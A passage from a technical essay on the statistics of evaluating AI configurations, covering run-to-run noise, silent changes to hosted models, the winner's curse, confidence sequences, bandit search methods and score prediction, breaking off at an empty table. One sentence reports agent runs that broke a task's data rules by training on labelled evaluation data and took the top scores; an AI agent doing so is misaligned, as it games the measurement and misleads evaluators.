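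Time limits can have larger effects. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer limit closed a 20-point gap between scaffolds running GPT-5.4 and reduced a 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points. Much of the apparent difference in ability was a difference in speed. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), removing both the memory and time limits raised scores by roughly 5% to 10%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now has a flat limit of eight hours per task, which frontier models rarely reach.

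A tight time limit also makes errors dependent, because agents may run out of time on many tasks at once when the model's server is slow. Segato mentions that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, although Anthropic has not measured this formally. Spreading each configuration's runs over several days and times of day reduces the risk of dependent errors.

Judge models may also add noise. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, repeated one configuration five times and got a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point quality index. About 60% of that variance came from formal checks of whether the agent had finished the task, not from the judges' scores. Of the 32 test scenarios, 15 passed every time, one always failed, and 16 gave mixed results.

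The judges' scores vary partly because the agent's work differs between runs. To measure a judge's own noise, an evaluator can have it grade the same saved output several times. Repeated grading does not reveal a bias that affects every configuration, such as a judge being too generous to all of them, so the evaluator also needs some grades from people or from a different judge.

### Silent changes during a campaign

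Companies that host models can change them without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found in their comparison of agents. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them, about 15%. All but three of the changes were to open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. The test requests one token and compares the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens with earlier values. It costs about 14 cents per model per year.

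Only some companies reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output and reports a test of it on 131 hosted models. The paper lists safety updates, cost savings and infrastructure changes as common reasons for modifying a model.

The bias caused by a change during a campaign depends on the order of the runs. Suppose a change halfway through lowers every score by 4 points. If the evaluator tested scaffold A in the first half and scaffold B in the second, the comparison would be wrong by 4 points, and the standard error would not reflect this error. If the runs were in random order, the change would affect both scaffolds about equally. The evaluator can also repeat one reference configuration every day and look for sudden shifts in its score.

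In the study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, every machine ran every pairing, so differences between machines could not bias the comparison between pairings. But the runs with the smaller model came before those with the larger one, so a change to the hosting service in between would have looked like a difference between the models.

Tasks can change too. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and in 43% of these the cause was something external that had changed since release, such as a software package or a website. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show how much evaluators must redo after a change. A change to the tasks or the agent's environment requires running everything again, a change to the grading requires only regrading, and other changes leave old results usable.

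Even a stable campaign can become outdated if the system later changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that such changes weaken the link between a published evaluation and the system people use.

### What shared tasks do to the average

When every configuration attempts the same tasks, all the scores share an error from the choice of tasks. To calculate its effect on the average, we can split the variance of a single score into three parts:

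- *C* is the variance between the true scores of configurations.
- *D* is the variance in difficulty between tasks.
- *R* is the remainder. It contains the run-to-run noise and the interaction between configurations and tasks, since some tasks suit some configurations better than others.

If *m* randomly chosen configurations each attempt the same *t* tasks once, the variance of the overall average is

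*C*/*m* + *D*/*t* + *R*/(*mt*)

Suppose *C* is 0.0025, so that true scores typically differ from their average by 5 points, and *D* and *R* are both 0.10. With 100 configurations and 200 tasks, the three terms are 0.000025, 0.0005 and 0.000005. Their sum is 0.00053, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points. A formula that treats all 20,000 runs as independent gives one of only 0.3 points.

Almost all of the error comes from the choice of tasks. Testing 1,000 configurations instead of 100 would take ten times as many runs and reduce the standard error only from 2.30 to 2.24 points. With fresh tasks for each configuration, *D* is also divided by *mt*, and the standard error falls to 0.6 points without extra runs.

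| Use of 20,000 runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 100 configurations, the same 200 tasks | 2.3 points |
| 20 configurations, the same 1,000 tasks | 1.5 points |
| 100 configurations, 200 tasks each from a pool of 2,000, every task used ten times | 0.9 points |
| 100 configurations, 200 fresh tasks each | 0.6 points |

Using fresh tasks for every configuration requires a pool of 20,000 tasks, which few benchmarks have, so the third row is a practical compromise. If the evaluator cares only about the 200 tasks in a benchmark, the *D* term disappears because there is no wider pool to generalise to.

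Tasks can also come in clusters, such as several questions about the same text or several bugs in the same program. Let ρ be the correlation between the difficulties of two tasks in a cluster. With clusters of *k* tasks, the *D* term grows by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

For clusters of five and a correlation of 0.4, this factor is 2.6. In the example with 200 shared tasks, the standard error rises from 2.3 to 3.6 points. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating the cluster, not the task, as the independent unit. Wang (2025) credits Miller (2024) with applying this correction to language models and calls its effect important in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

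### Why comparisons benefit from shared tasks

When two configurations are compared on the same tasks, task difficulty cancels, so the variance of the difference between their scores is 2*R*/*t*, compared with 2(*D* + *R*)/*t* if each configuration has its own tasks. With 200 tasks and the components above, the standard error is 3.2 points for shared tasks and 4.5 points for separate tasks. Each configuration would need twice as many separate tasks to match the precision of shared ones. Shared tasks are therefore better for finding the best configuration, and separate tasks are better for estimating an average.

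Equal values of *D* and *R* are fairly realistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models on shared questions is about the same as the variance of one model's score. In the notation here, 2*R* is about equal to *D* + *R*, so *R* is about equal to *D*. Configurations of the same model are probably more alike than different models are, so *R* may be smaller for them and the advantage of shared tasks larger.

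Wang also found that, in comparisons on shared questions, the noise from repeated answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Repeating runs therefore helps when there are no more questions to add. HumanEval, for example, has only 164 programming problems. If two models each answered a separate set of questions once, their scores would have to differ by 11 points to be significantly different. Using the same questions for both models reduces this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

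### A repeat or a new configuration?

In 2010 Ankenman, Nelson and Staum extended Gaussian-process emulators to noisy simulators with a method called stochastic kriging. It separates the noise at each tested point, which is the source of the nugget term, from uncertainty about the surface between points. It also shows that the best number of repeats at a point is proportional to the square root of the product of the noise variance there and a measure of how much the point influences predictions elsewhere.

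Before each run, the method of Binois and colleagues (2019) looks several steps ahead and chooses either a repeat at an old point or a run at a new one, whichever will reduce the average variance of the predictions more. For an AI system, a repeat is another batch of tasks for a configuration that the evaluator has already tested.

The earlier temperature example shows when a repeat is better. The prior standard deviation is 10 points, the length-scale is 0.3, and each task adds noise with a variance of 2,500 squared points. The evaluator has run one batch of tasks at temperature 0.5 and can run a second batch of the same size, either at 0.5 again or at 0.8. The table shows how much each choice reduces the prediction variance, in squared points, averaged over temperatures from 0 to 1.

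| Tasks in each batch | Repeat at 0.5 | New test at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 24.5 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 21.0 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

With 200 tasks, the first batch has already measured the score at 0.5 quite well, so testing the new temperature is far more useful than testing 0.5 again. With one task, almost everything about 0.5 is still unknown, and testing it again is slightly better because it is in the middle of the range, where its score helps predict the scores at more of the other temperatures.

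Setup costs also favour more tasks per configuration. A new scaffold or environment may take hours to install. If setting up a configuration costs as much as *s* runs, and each configuration has its own tasks, the number of tasks per configuration that gives the most accurate average is

√(*s*(*D* + *R*)/*C*)

With the components used above, this is √(80*s*). If setup costs as much as 20 runs, the evaluator should run 40 tasks per configuration.

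Repeating a task is most useful when its result is still in doubt. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for counting the prompts on which a system succeeds with more than a given probability. The method keeps a probability distribution for the success rate on each prompt, and repeats the prompt that is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the count.

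For example, take a threshold of 50% and assume that all success rates are equally likely beforehand. If one prompt succeeds in five of five attempts, the chance that its true rate is below 50% is only 1.6%. If a second prompt succeeds in three of five, the chance is 34%. The second prompt contributes about 15 times as much variance to the count of prompts below the threshold, so the next run should go to it.

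On two small agent benchmarks, one with 15 tasks and the other with 27, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than repeating every prompt equally often. It gained little on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the model responded the same way to nearly all of them.

### Stopping early and the winner's curse

An evaluator can also create errors by using the results so far to decide when to stop, a problem called optional stopping. Suppose that two configurations are equally good, and that the evaluator compares them after every batch of tasks and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false positive is 5% with one comparison, about 19% with ten comparisons at equal intervals, and about 37% with 100. An evaluator willing to continue forever would eventually find a significant difference.

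When an evaluator picks the highest of many scores, that score is usually high partly because of luck. This effect, called the winner's curse, is why the best of Liu's 32 sets of agent components did worse over ten seeds.

The size of the bias depends on the variance components. If 100 configurations attempt the same 200 tasks, their measured scores have a variance of *C* + *R*/200, or 0.003, around their common average. The highest score will be about 13.7 points above that average, but that configuration's true advantage will be only about 11.4 points, an overstatement of about 2.3 points. Giving each configuration separate tasks adds noise and increases the overstatement to about 4.2 points.

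High scores can be misleading for reasons other than luck. Ten of the 312 runs in the flight-delay experiment broke the task's data rules, for example by training on labelled evaluation data, and the seven highest-scoring runs were all among them.

### Eight A/B tests of a chatbot

Zhu and colleagues give a rare example of the winner's curse in a deployed system. They used their prompt-optimisation method, SAGE, to improve a mental-health chatbot over eight cycles. In each cycle, SAGE analysed recent conversations and proposed new prompts, which clinical experts reviewed. An A/B test then randomly assigned users to the current prompt or one of up to three candidates for about 48 hours. The company adopted the candidate with the largest gain in next-day retention, the share of users who return the following day, unless it failed checks for safety or sycophancy. In the third cycle, no candidate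 beat the current prompt.

Multiplying the seven measured gains gives a relative increase of 29.4%. Only two of the seven were clear improvements on their own. Because each was the largest gain measured in its cycle, the total is almost certainly too high.

Zhu and colleagues corrected it by shrinkage, which pulls each measured gain towards the average for all 19 candidates, including the losing ones. The corrected gain is

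μ + *b*(*y* − μ), with *b* = τ²/(τ² + *s*²)

Here *y* is the measured gain, *s* is now its standard error, μ is the average true gain and τ is the standard deviation of the true gains. The estimates were 1.02% for μ and 1.88% for τ. The typical standard error, 3.05%, was larger than τ, so most measured gains shrank a lot.

| Cycle | Measured gain | Standard error | *b* | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
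| 1 | 5.9% | 5.0% | 0.12 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.32 | 1.5% |
| 3 | none | – | – | 0% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.15 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 2.4% | 0.37 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 2.4% | 0.38 | 1.3% |
| 7 | 3.1% | 2.2% | 0.43 | 1.9% |
| 8 | 6.5% | 3.1% | 0.27 | 2.5% |

The corrected gains compound to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. A second correction, which estimated the selection bias by simulating the selection process, gave 11.1%.

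The improvement is probably real, but the interval is too narrow. It treats μ as known, although an average over 19 measurements this noisy has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. This matters because seven gains of 1.02% multiply to 7.4%, more than half of the corrected total. Allowing for the uncertainty in μ would bring the lower end of the interval close to zero. The calculation also assumes that the cycles are independent, but some users may have taken part in several.

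A group of users who kept the original prompt throughout would have provided a direct check. The company's policy did not allow this because it would have left those users with a prompt the company believed was worse. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but other parts of the app were also changing.

### Confirmation runs

The simplest remedy for the winner's curse is to test the winner again and report only the new result. In the example with 100 configurations, the evaluator could run the winner and a baseline on 800 new tasks. This takes 1,600 runs, or 8% of the original budget, and gives an unbiased estimate of the difference with a standard error of 1.6 points. The tasks should be new, since a configuration may have won partly because the original tasks happened to suit it.

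In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used one set of flights to pick the best rule-abiding program from three attempts, then scored it on another set. The selected programs beat single attempts by 0.0081 (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), although there were too few runs to show which agent was better.

Confirmation data can still be too similar to the development data. Here, both sets of flights came from 2006. On flights from 2007, the programs kept only about a third of their improvement over the starting code.

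### Confidence sequences

For optional stopping, the evaluator can use a confidence sequence, which Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true score at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence provides an interval after every run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true score. The evaluator can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

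For scores between 0 and 1, one version has the following half-width after *n* independent runs:

(1/(2*n*)) × √((*n* + *k*) ln((*n* + *k*)/(*k*α²)))

Here α is 0.05 for a 95% sequence, and *k* is a number that the evaluator fixes beforehand to decide at which sample sizes the intervals are tightest. With *k* = 50, the half-widths are:

| Runs | Ordinary interval, pass rate near 50% | Confidence sequence |
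|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 points | 25.9 points |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 10.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.9 points |

The sequence is wider, but it can save runs when the result is clear. If a configuration must pass at least 70% of tasks and its true pass rate is 90%, the evaluator could typically stop after about 75 tasks instead of 200.

The guarantee requires independent runs and a system that does not change. It also covers only one configuration at a time. If the evaluator monitors 100 configurations and wants a 95% chance that every interval is correct throughout, a simple solution is to divide α by 100, which makes the intervals wider.

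Recent methods for AI evaluation solve parts of this problem. Kher and colleagues note that their probability distributions remain valid when earlier results determine which prompt comes next, but these distributions depend on the assumed prior and do not guarantee 95% coverage at every stopping time. Rules for when to stop a search, such as the Gittins-index method of Xie, He and Cao, instead weigh the expected benefit of another run against its cost.

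Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use results from earlier models to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly. Their method picks questions at random, favouring the informative ones, and uses the prediction errors on those questions to correct the estimate. It gives more weight to errors on questions that were less likely to be picked, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In their experiments, the method needed as few as one-fifth as many questions as random selection for an interval of the same width.

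These intervals assume a large number of questions, fixed in advance, so they do not allow early stopping. They also apply only to the questions in the benchmark, not to a wider pool. Wu and colleagues considered a standard bound that holds for any sample size, but with 1,200 questions it gave a margin of ±157 percentage points. They think much tighter bounds may be possible.

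## Replays on stored results: finding the best or worst configuration

To test whether an adaptive method usually finds the best configuration, researchers replay it on complete tables of existing results. One live campaign cannot show this, because the evaluator never learns the true scores of configurations that received few or no tests.

### How a replay works

The table has a row for each configuration, a column for each task and one score in every cell. All the scores start hidden. The method reveals one cell at a time, uses each score to choose the next cell, and returns a winner when the budget runs out. The usual measure of success is simple regret, the average of the best row minus the average of the chosen row. No model has to run, so researchers can repeat the search many times. Xie and colleagues ran their method 20 times on each of five tables for the GSM8K mathematics problems.

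A replay leaves out several difficulties of a real campaign. The full table of results already exists, so the list of configurations is fixed and scores arrive instantly. In one replay described below, an adaptive method needed about 9,900 runs in batches of 32, or roughly 310 rounds. If each round of agent attempts took an hour, the search would last about 13 days, whereas an evaluator with enough machines could do all the runs of a fixed design at once.

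The "truth" in a replay is an average over a finite set of tasks. With 1,000 tasks and the variance components from the earlier example, the difference between two rows has a standard error of 1.4 points. Because of the winner's curse, a configuration that leads the table by half a point may not be the best on new tasks. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, allow for this by also counting a choice as correct if it is within 0.1 points or 1 point of the top, or not significantly different from it.

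Most tables also store only one answer per cell, so a replay cannot show how the search would change if a second attempt gave a different result. The five GSM8K tables come from separate sets of model answers, which partly addresses this.

### Configurations as arms of a bandit

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and has to decide which arm to pull next. Here each configuration is an arm with an unknown average score, and each run is a pull. The simplest methods don't need a measure of how similar two arms are, so they work even if similar prompts have unrelated scores.

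The difficulty depends on how close the other configurations are to the best one. If a configuration's true score is Δ below the best, the number of runs needed to rule it out is roughly proportional to 1/Δ². Zhou and colleagues add this up over all the other configurations to get a difficulty score:

*H* = Σ 1/Δ<sub>i</sub>²

One of their tables covers 154 models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo judging the responses. GPT-4 Turbo is also one of the 154 models and scores clearly highest. Removing it from the table raises *H* from 966 to 4,462. For 205 prompts given to a single model on GSM8K, *H* is 107,445, because many of the prompts score almost equally well.

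Their first method, UCB-E, comes from earlier bandit research. It gives each configuration an index,

average score so far + √(*a*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of runs so far and *a* controls how much the method explores. The configuration with the highest index gets the next run, on a random task that it has not yet attempted.

Thompson sampling, another common rule, uses random draws instead of a bonus. It keeps a probability distribution for each configuration's pass rate, draws one value from each distribution, and tests the configuration with the highest value. The table shows one step of each rule for three configurations, with *a* set to 1 and all pass rates treated as equally likely before testing.

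| Configuration | Passed so far | Average | Bonus | UCB-E index | Chance that Thompson sampling picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 70% |
| B | 13 of 20 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 30% |
| C | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.52 | under 1% |

UCB-E tests B, because B could still be better than A. If B then failed three tasks in a row, its index would drop to 0.77 and UCB-E would test A next. Neither rule is likely to test C again.

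In the replays, UCB-E reliably found the best of the 153 remaining AlpacaEval models with 8% of the table, while methods that chose runs at random needed 80% to 90%. Zhou and colleagues summarise their methods as needing 5% to 15% of a full evaluation, although the hardest table required more than 20%.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With *T* runs and *m* configurations, the chance of a wrong answer is at most

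2*Tm* exp(−(*T* − *m*)/(18*H*))

Even for the easiest table, which has only 123,970 cells, this bound stays above 100% until about 320,000 runs. The guarantee also requires *a* to be set according to *H*, which an evaluator does not know. Zhou and colleagues set *a* to 1 because that worked best on their tables, so the evidence for this setting comes from the same replays.

### FormatSpread's search for the best and worst prompts

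FormatSpread, a method by Sclar and colleagues, estimates the spread between the best and worst formats of a prompt. It uses half the budget to look for the best format by Thompson sampling, and the other half to look for the worst by testing the format with the lowest random draw. The second search starts with all the results of the first. Each round runs one format on 20 new questions.

They compared three ways of spending 51,200 runs on 320 formats, averaged over 31 sets of questions:

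| Method | Error in the spread |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1 point |
| Equal allocation, 160 runs per format | 4 points |
| Upper-confidence rule | 11 points |

The upper-confidence rule used a bonus of 2√(ln *t*/*n*), where *t* is the number of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, a format with 160 runs would still get a bonus of 42 points, compared with 8 points under the UCB-E formula. A bonus that large outweighs most differences between formats, which should make the rule behave like equal allocation. But that does not fully explain why the rule did worse. The result is evidence against this setting rather than against upper-confidence rules in general.

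Sclar and colleagues also ran FormatSpread live on GPT-3.5, at an average cost of under $10 per set of questions. The median spread over 320 formats was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. These figures depend on the number of formats tested. Going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points for about 17% of the question sets.

### Dropping configurations in rounds

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* that the standard upper-confidence rule is designed to maximize the total reward across all tests, whereas an evaluator cares only about the final choice. One alternative is successive rejects, which tests all the remaining candidates equally, drops the one with the lowest score, and repeats. Successive halving drops the lower half each time.

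With 100 configurations and 20,000 runs, successive halving would go roughly as follows:

| Round | Configurations left | New tasks for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 28 |
| 2 | 50 | 57 |
| 3 | 25 | 114 |
| 4 | 13 | 219 |
| 5 | 7 | 408 |
| 6 | 4 | 714 |
| 7 | 2 | 1,428 |

If there are enough tasks, the two finalists attempt nearly 3,000 each, compared with 200 under equal allocation.

The main risk is dropping the best configuration early. Suppose its true score is 12.5 points above the average, a typical lead for the best of 100 if true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. If each configuration attempts its own set of 28 tasks, the best one has about a 7% chance of finishing the first round in the lower half. If all configurations attempt the same 28 tasks, the chance is about 2%, because differences in task difficulty cancel.

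Lyu, Nejma and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, combine successive rejects with shared tasks. The method has no settings to tune, and they prove that its guarantee improves as the models' answers become more similar. Across 15 benchmarks, it had the lowest average error rate of the methods they compared, and it could cut the cost of finding the best model to about a third.

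### Predicting the missing cells

Sharing tasks makes comparisons fairer, but it does not use one configuration's results to predict another's. Zhou and colleagues' second method does this in four steps:

1. Run a random 5% of the table.
2. Give each configuration a number *u* and each task a number *v*, chosen so that the products *uv* match the observed scores as closely as possible. The products also predict the missing scores.
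3. Repeat the fit 64 times, leaving out some of the scores at random each time. If the 64 predictions for a cell disagree, that cell is uncertain.
4. Choose the configuration with the highest estimated average plus uncertainty, and run it on the task with the most uncertain prediction. Then return to step 2.

On the two hardest tables, which compared prompts for a single model, this method saved about 10% of the table relative to UCB-E. On easy tables such as AlpacaEval, it used 2% to 3% more. The method did clearly worse on the GSM8K prompts when it kept the predicted averages but picked tasks at random.

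A single number cannot show that a configuration is strong at arithmetic and weak at law, so the predictions can favour the wrong configuration. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) corrects for this with a method called PULSE. Suppose a configuration has attempted 200 of 1,000 tasks, and the predictions for the other 800 contain 40 passes too many. PULSE runs a randomly chosen task from the 800, subtracts the predicted score from the actual one, and multiplies the difference by 800. The result is −40 on average, so adding it to the predicted total removes the error on average. A single correction is very noisy, so PULSE averages over many.

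If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the true scores, the corrected estimate has at most 1 − ρ² of the variance of an estimate that uses only observed scores. At a correlation of 0.7, the correction removes about half of the variance. PULSE can also give poor predictions less weight. In replays with about 2,200 models, it needed up to 46% fewer runs than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. However, it learned about the tasks from the complete results of other models, which an evaluator with a new benchmark would not have.

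Savings also vary widely between datasets. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) presents a method for choosing which questions to label. Across 23 datasets, it found the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative.

### Estimating good and bad prompts together

An evaluator may want to know how a model does with a typical prompt or a poor one, not just the best. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the whole distribution of scores over a list of prompt templates. Their method, PromptEval, borrows a model from educational testing. The probability that template *i* leads to a correct answer on task *j* is

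1/(1 + exp(−(θ<sub>i</sub> − β<sub>j</sub>)))

where θ<sub>i</sub> measures the quality of the template and β<sub>j</sub> the difficulty of the task. The method spreads the runs evenly over templates and tasks, fits the model, and fills in the untested cells with predicted probabilities.

With 200 runs and 100 templates, each template gets two runs, so its raw pass rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The model improves on this raw rate by adjusting for the difficulty of the two tasks. It can also predict θ<sub>i</sub> from features of the template, such as its punctuation or an embedding of its text, so that results from similar templates contribute to each estimate.

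On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated quantiles over 100 templates using as many runs as two full single-template evaluations, or 2% of the table. For the median, 200 runs on a subject were often enough. The 5% and 95% quantiles needed more runs, which is a drawback for an evaluator concerned about poor prompts.

The formula also assumes that a better template raises the odds of success by the same factor on every task. A template that fails only on questions with long answers would break this assumption, and the proof that the estimates converge to the truth would then not apply.

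Maia Polo and colleagues also used the model to search for the best template, dropping weak ones in rounds. The templates this search chose were closer to the best than those from an earlier method that used the same features.

### Unequal costs and a rule for stopping

Most of these methods treat every run as equally expensive and need a budget in advance. GittinsEval, from Xie and colleagues, allows costs to differ and needs no preset budget. The evaluator sets how much expected improvement in the final score would justify each run. At the default setting, with all runs costing the same, another 100 runs are worthwhile only if they are expected to improve the final choice by at least 1 point.

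The method then calculates a Gittins index for each configuration. The index is the guaranteed score that would be exactly as good for the evaluator as testing the configuration further. Further testing is worthwhile only if the guaranteed score on offer is lower than the index. The index is higher for configurations that look promising, have uncertain scores or use little of the budget.

GittinsEval tests the configuration with the highest index on a small batch of tasks, updates its estimate, and repeats. It signals a stop when the configuration with the highest index has already attempted every task. Xie and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best expected result, net of costs, if scores are normally distributed, configurations are independent, and only a fully tested configuration can win.

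If an evaluator has to choose earlier, the method recommends the configuration with the highest estimate minus one standard deviation. In the example with three configurations, a prior of 50 points with a standard deviation of 20 gives 64 points for A and 52 for B. The evaluator would choose A if the budget ended now, even though UCB-E would test B next. In one GSM8K replay, the recommendation changed 38 times with this rule, compared with 139 times without it. With a prior fitted to the benchmark, the number of changes fell only from 49 to 37, and the average regret did not improve.

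GittinsEval often reached near-zero regret after 1% to 2% of the evaluations in the full table. On GSM8K, with 122 configurations and 1,000 tasks, 1% is about ten runs per configuration. The stopping signal usually came after 1% to 10% of the evaluations. On GSM8K it could not have come much earlier, because testing one configuration on every task takes 0.8% of the table.

These percentages are probably optimistic for a new campaign. The more successful version of GittinsEval took its prior from average scores in the same tables, and Xie and colleagues say that a real user would have to get this information elsewhere. They also used these benchmarks to choose the price of a run and the batch sizes. The GSM8K configurations came from 11 older models, including GPT-2, which made many of them easy to rule out. Variants of one frontier agent would have much closer scores.

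The comparisons also show when it helps to treat configurations as related. On GSM8K and the physical-reasoning benchmark PIQA, GittinsEval, which treats configurations as independent, reached low regret at a much lower cost than two Bayesian-optimization methods that predict scores from a configuration's features. Thompson sampling, which also treats configurations as independent, did about as well as GittinsEval when all runs cost the same. But Bayesian optimization did better on some MMLU subjects with few questions. Each subject had 1,500 configurations, from 15 models and 100 templates. For a subject with 100 questions, a budget of 1% of the table allows one run per configuration, which is too little to judge each configuration separately but enough to learn which models are good.

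### Repeated attempts at the same prompt

Kher and colleagues' method, which counts the prompts a system handles reliably, also fits the bandit view, with each prompt as an arm and each repeated answer as a pull. On questions from the web-search benchmark GAIA, it needed about 8 runs per question, while taking prompts in turn needed 14 to reach the same accuracy.

A single run can greatly overstate how reliable an agent is. The agent answered 17 of the 27 GAIA questions correctly in one run, but the most likely number of questions it would answer correctly more than 90% of the time was six.

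The method's gain on JailbreakBench was small because the threshold was high. It was counting the harmful requests that the model refuses more than 95% of the time. If all refusal rates are equally likely beforehand, a prompt needs 58 refusals in a row before there is a 95% chance that its true rate exceeds 95%. Almost every prompt therefore needs many repeats, and choosing between prompts saves few runs. For a threshold of 80%, 13 refusals in a row are enough. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the method saved 54% to 84% of the runs because it could quickly move on to the few doubtful prompts.

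Choosing repeats separately for two systems can distort a comparison, because the extra runs then go to different prompts for each system. Kher and colleagues instead choose the prompt most informative about both systems and run both on it. In a simulation where each system averaged half a run per prompt, this method identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for taking prompts in turn.

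### The poor map that a search leaves behind

A search for the best configuration measures the others imprecisely. In the successive-halving example, 50 configurations drop out after 28 tasks each, so their scores have a standard error of about 8.5 points, compared with 3.2 points if every configuration attempted 200 tasks. The loss is smaller near the top. Zhou and colleagues found that their adaptive methods also ranked the ten best configurations more accurately than random sampling did.

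The recorded scores of eliminated configurations are also too low on average, because bad luck is one reason a configuration is eliminated. If a configuration with an average true score is eliminated in the first round, its recorded score will be about 7 points too low on average. An evaluator who used these scores to estimate the main effect of a tool or a prompt could be misled.

Adaptive allocation can also be used to score every item accurately, rather than to find the best or worst one. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* describes a method for repeated scoring by a judge model that tries to minimize the largest error on any item. It gives more runs to items with more variable scores, whether those scores are high or low. An item whose scores have five times the variance of another's needs about five times as many runs for the same precision.

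An evaluator who wants to learn both how scores vary across configurations and which configuration is best can split the budget. With 20,000 runs, the first 10,000 could test 100 well-spread configurations on 100 tasks each, with a standard error of about 4.5 points per score. The evaluator could use the other 10,000 to search among the highest-scoring configurations. Averages and main effects should then be estimated from the first half only, since the search favors configurations that scored well early on.

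## Replays on stored results: predicting scores from few runs

A search for the best configuration needs accurate scores only near the top. An evaluator who wants an accurate score for every configuration can save runs by predicting some of the results with a surrogate, a model that takes little compute to run, such as an emulator. A surrogate needs some measure of similarity, such as the distance between settings. Several recent methods instead treat two test questions as similar if earlier models got similar results on them.

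### A map of researchers' choices

In an early example, *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022), Bell, Kampman and colleagues applied multiverse analysis to the training of image classifiers. This method, borrowed from psychology, repeats a study under many reasonable combinations of choices to see whether its conclusion holds. Training a network for every combination would take too much compute, so they fitted a Gaussian process to a sample of the combinations. They started with points from a Sobol sequence, then added batches of runs that would most reduce the posterior variance over the whole space.

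One case study compared two training algorithms, Adam and SGD with momentum, at 96 combinations of two settings. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates (the size of each training step), and Adam did better outside it. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the difference between the two, so a comparison at a single learning rate could favour either algorithm.

The other case study varied the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples in each training step), the network and the dataset. Of 224 runs, 100 trained well enough to use. Accuracy had almost no correlation with the learning rate and only a weak one with the batch size. But for two of the three datasets, accuracy on the map stayed high as long as the learning rate and batch size increased together. The statistical evidence for this interaction was weak, since the data were only 1.7 times as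 probable under a kernel with the interaction as under an additive one.

Learning rates and batch sizes have natural distances between their values, but networks and datasets don't, so Bell and colleagues estimated a table of correlations for them from the results. The three networks behaved alike, but the third dataset was negatively correlated with the other two, probably because no network learned to classify its test images.

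### Other models' scores as a measure of distance

Later studies emulate a different function, which maps a test question to one new model's score on it. The evaluator runs the new model on a few questions, then uses stored results from earlier models to predict its scores on the rest.

ProEval, developed by Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calculates the kernel directly from the stored results. If *y*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the score of earlier model *i* on question *x*, and *ȳ*(*x*) is the average over *N* earlier models, then

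*k*(*x*, *x*′) = (1/(*N* − 1)) Σ (*y*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) − *ȳ*(*x*)) (*y*<sub>i</sub>(*x*′) − *ȳ*(*x*′))

Here is a small example with four earlier models, where 1 means a failure. Suppose the new model fails question A and the noise variance is 0.1.

| Question | Earlier models' results | Covariance with A | Predicted chance that the new model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | already tested |
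| B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 88% |
| C | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.33 | 12% |

The prediction does not depend on the wording of the questions, so the result on A would still change the prediction for B even if A were about arithmetic and B about law.

If the benchmark has no results from earlier models, ProEval uses distances between text embeddings of the questions, either raw or tuned on results from other benchmarks. In both cases, it picks questions by the Bayesian-quadrature rule.

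Huang and colleagues tested ProEval on stored results from 16 models and nine benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, visual reasoning and safety judgements. Their most detailed results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a budget of 1% of each benchmark. The table shows the error in the model's estimated failure rate, averaged over the nine benchmarks.

| Source of the kernel | Questions chosen by the rule | Questions chosen at random |
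|---|---|---|
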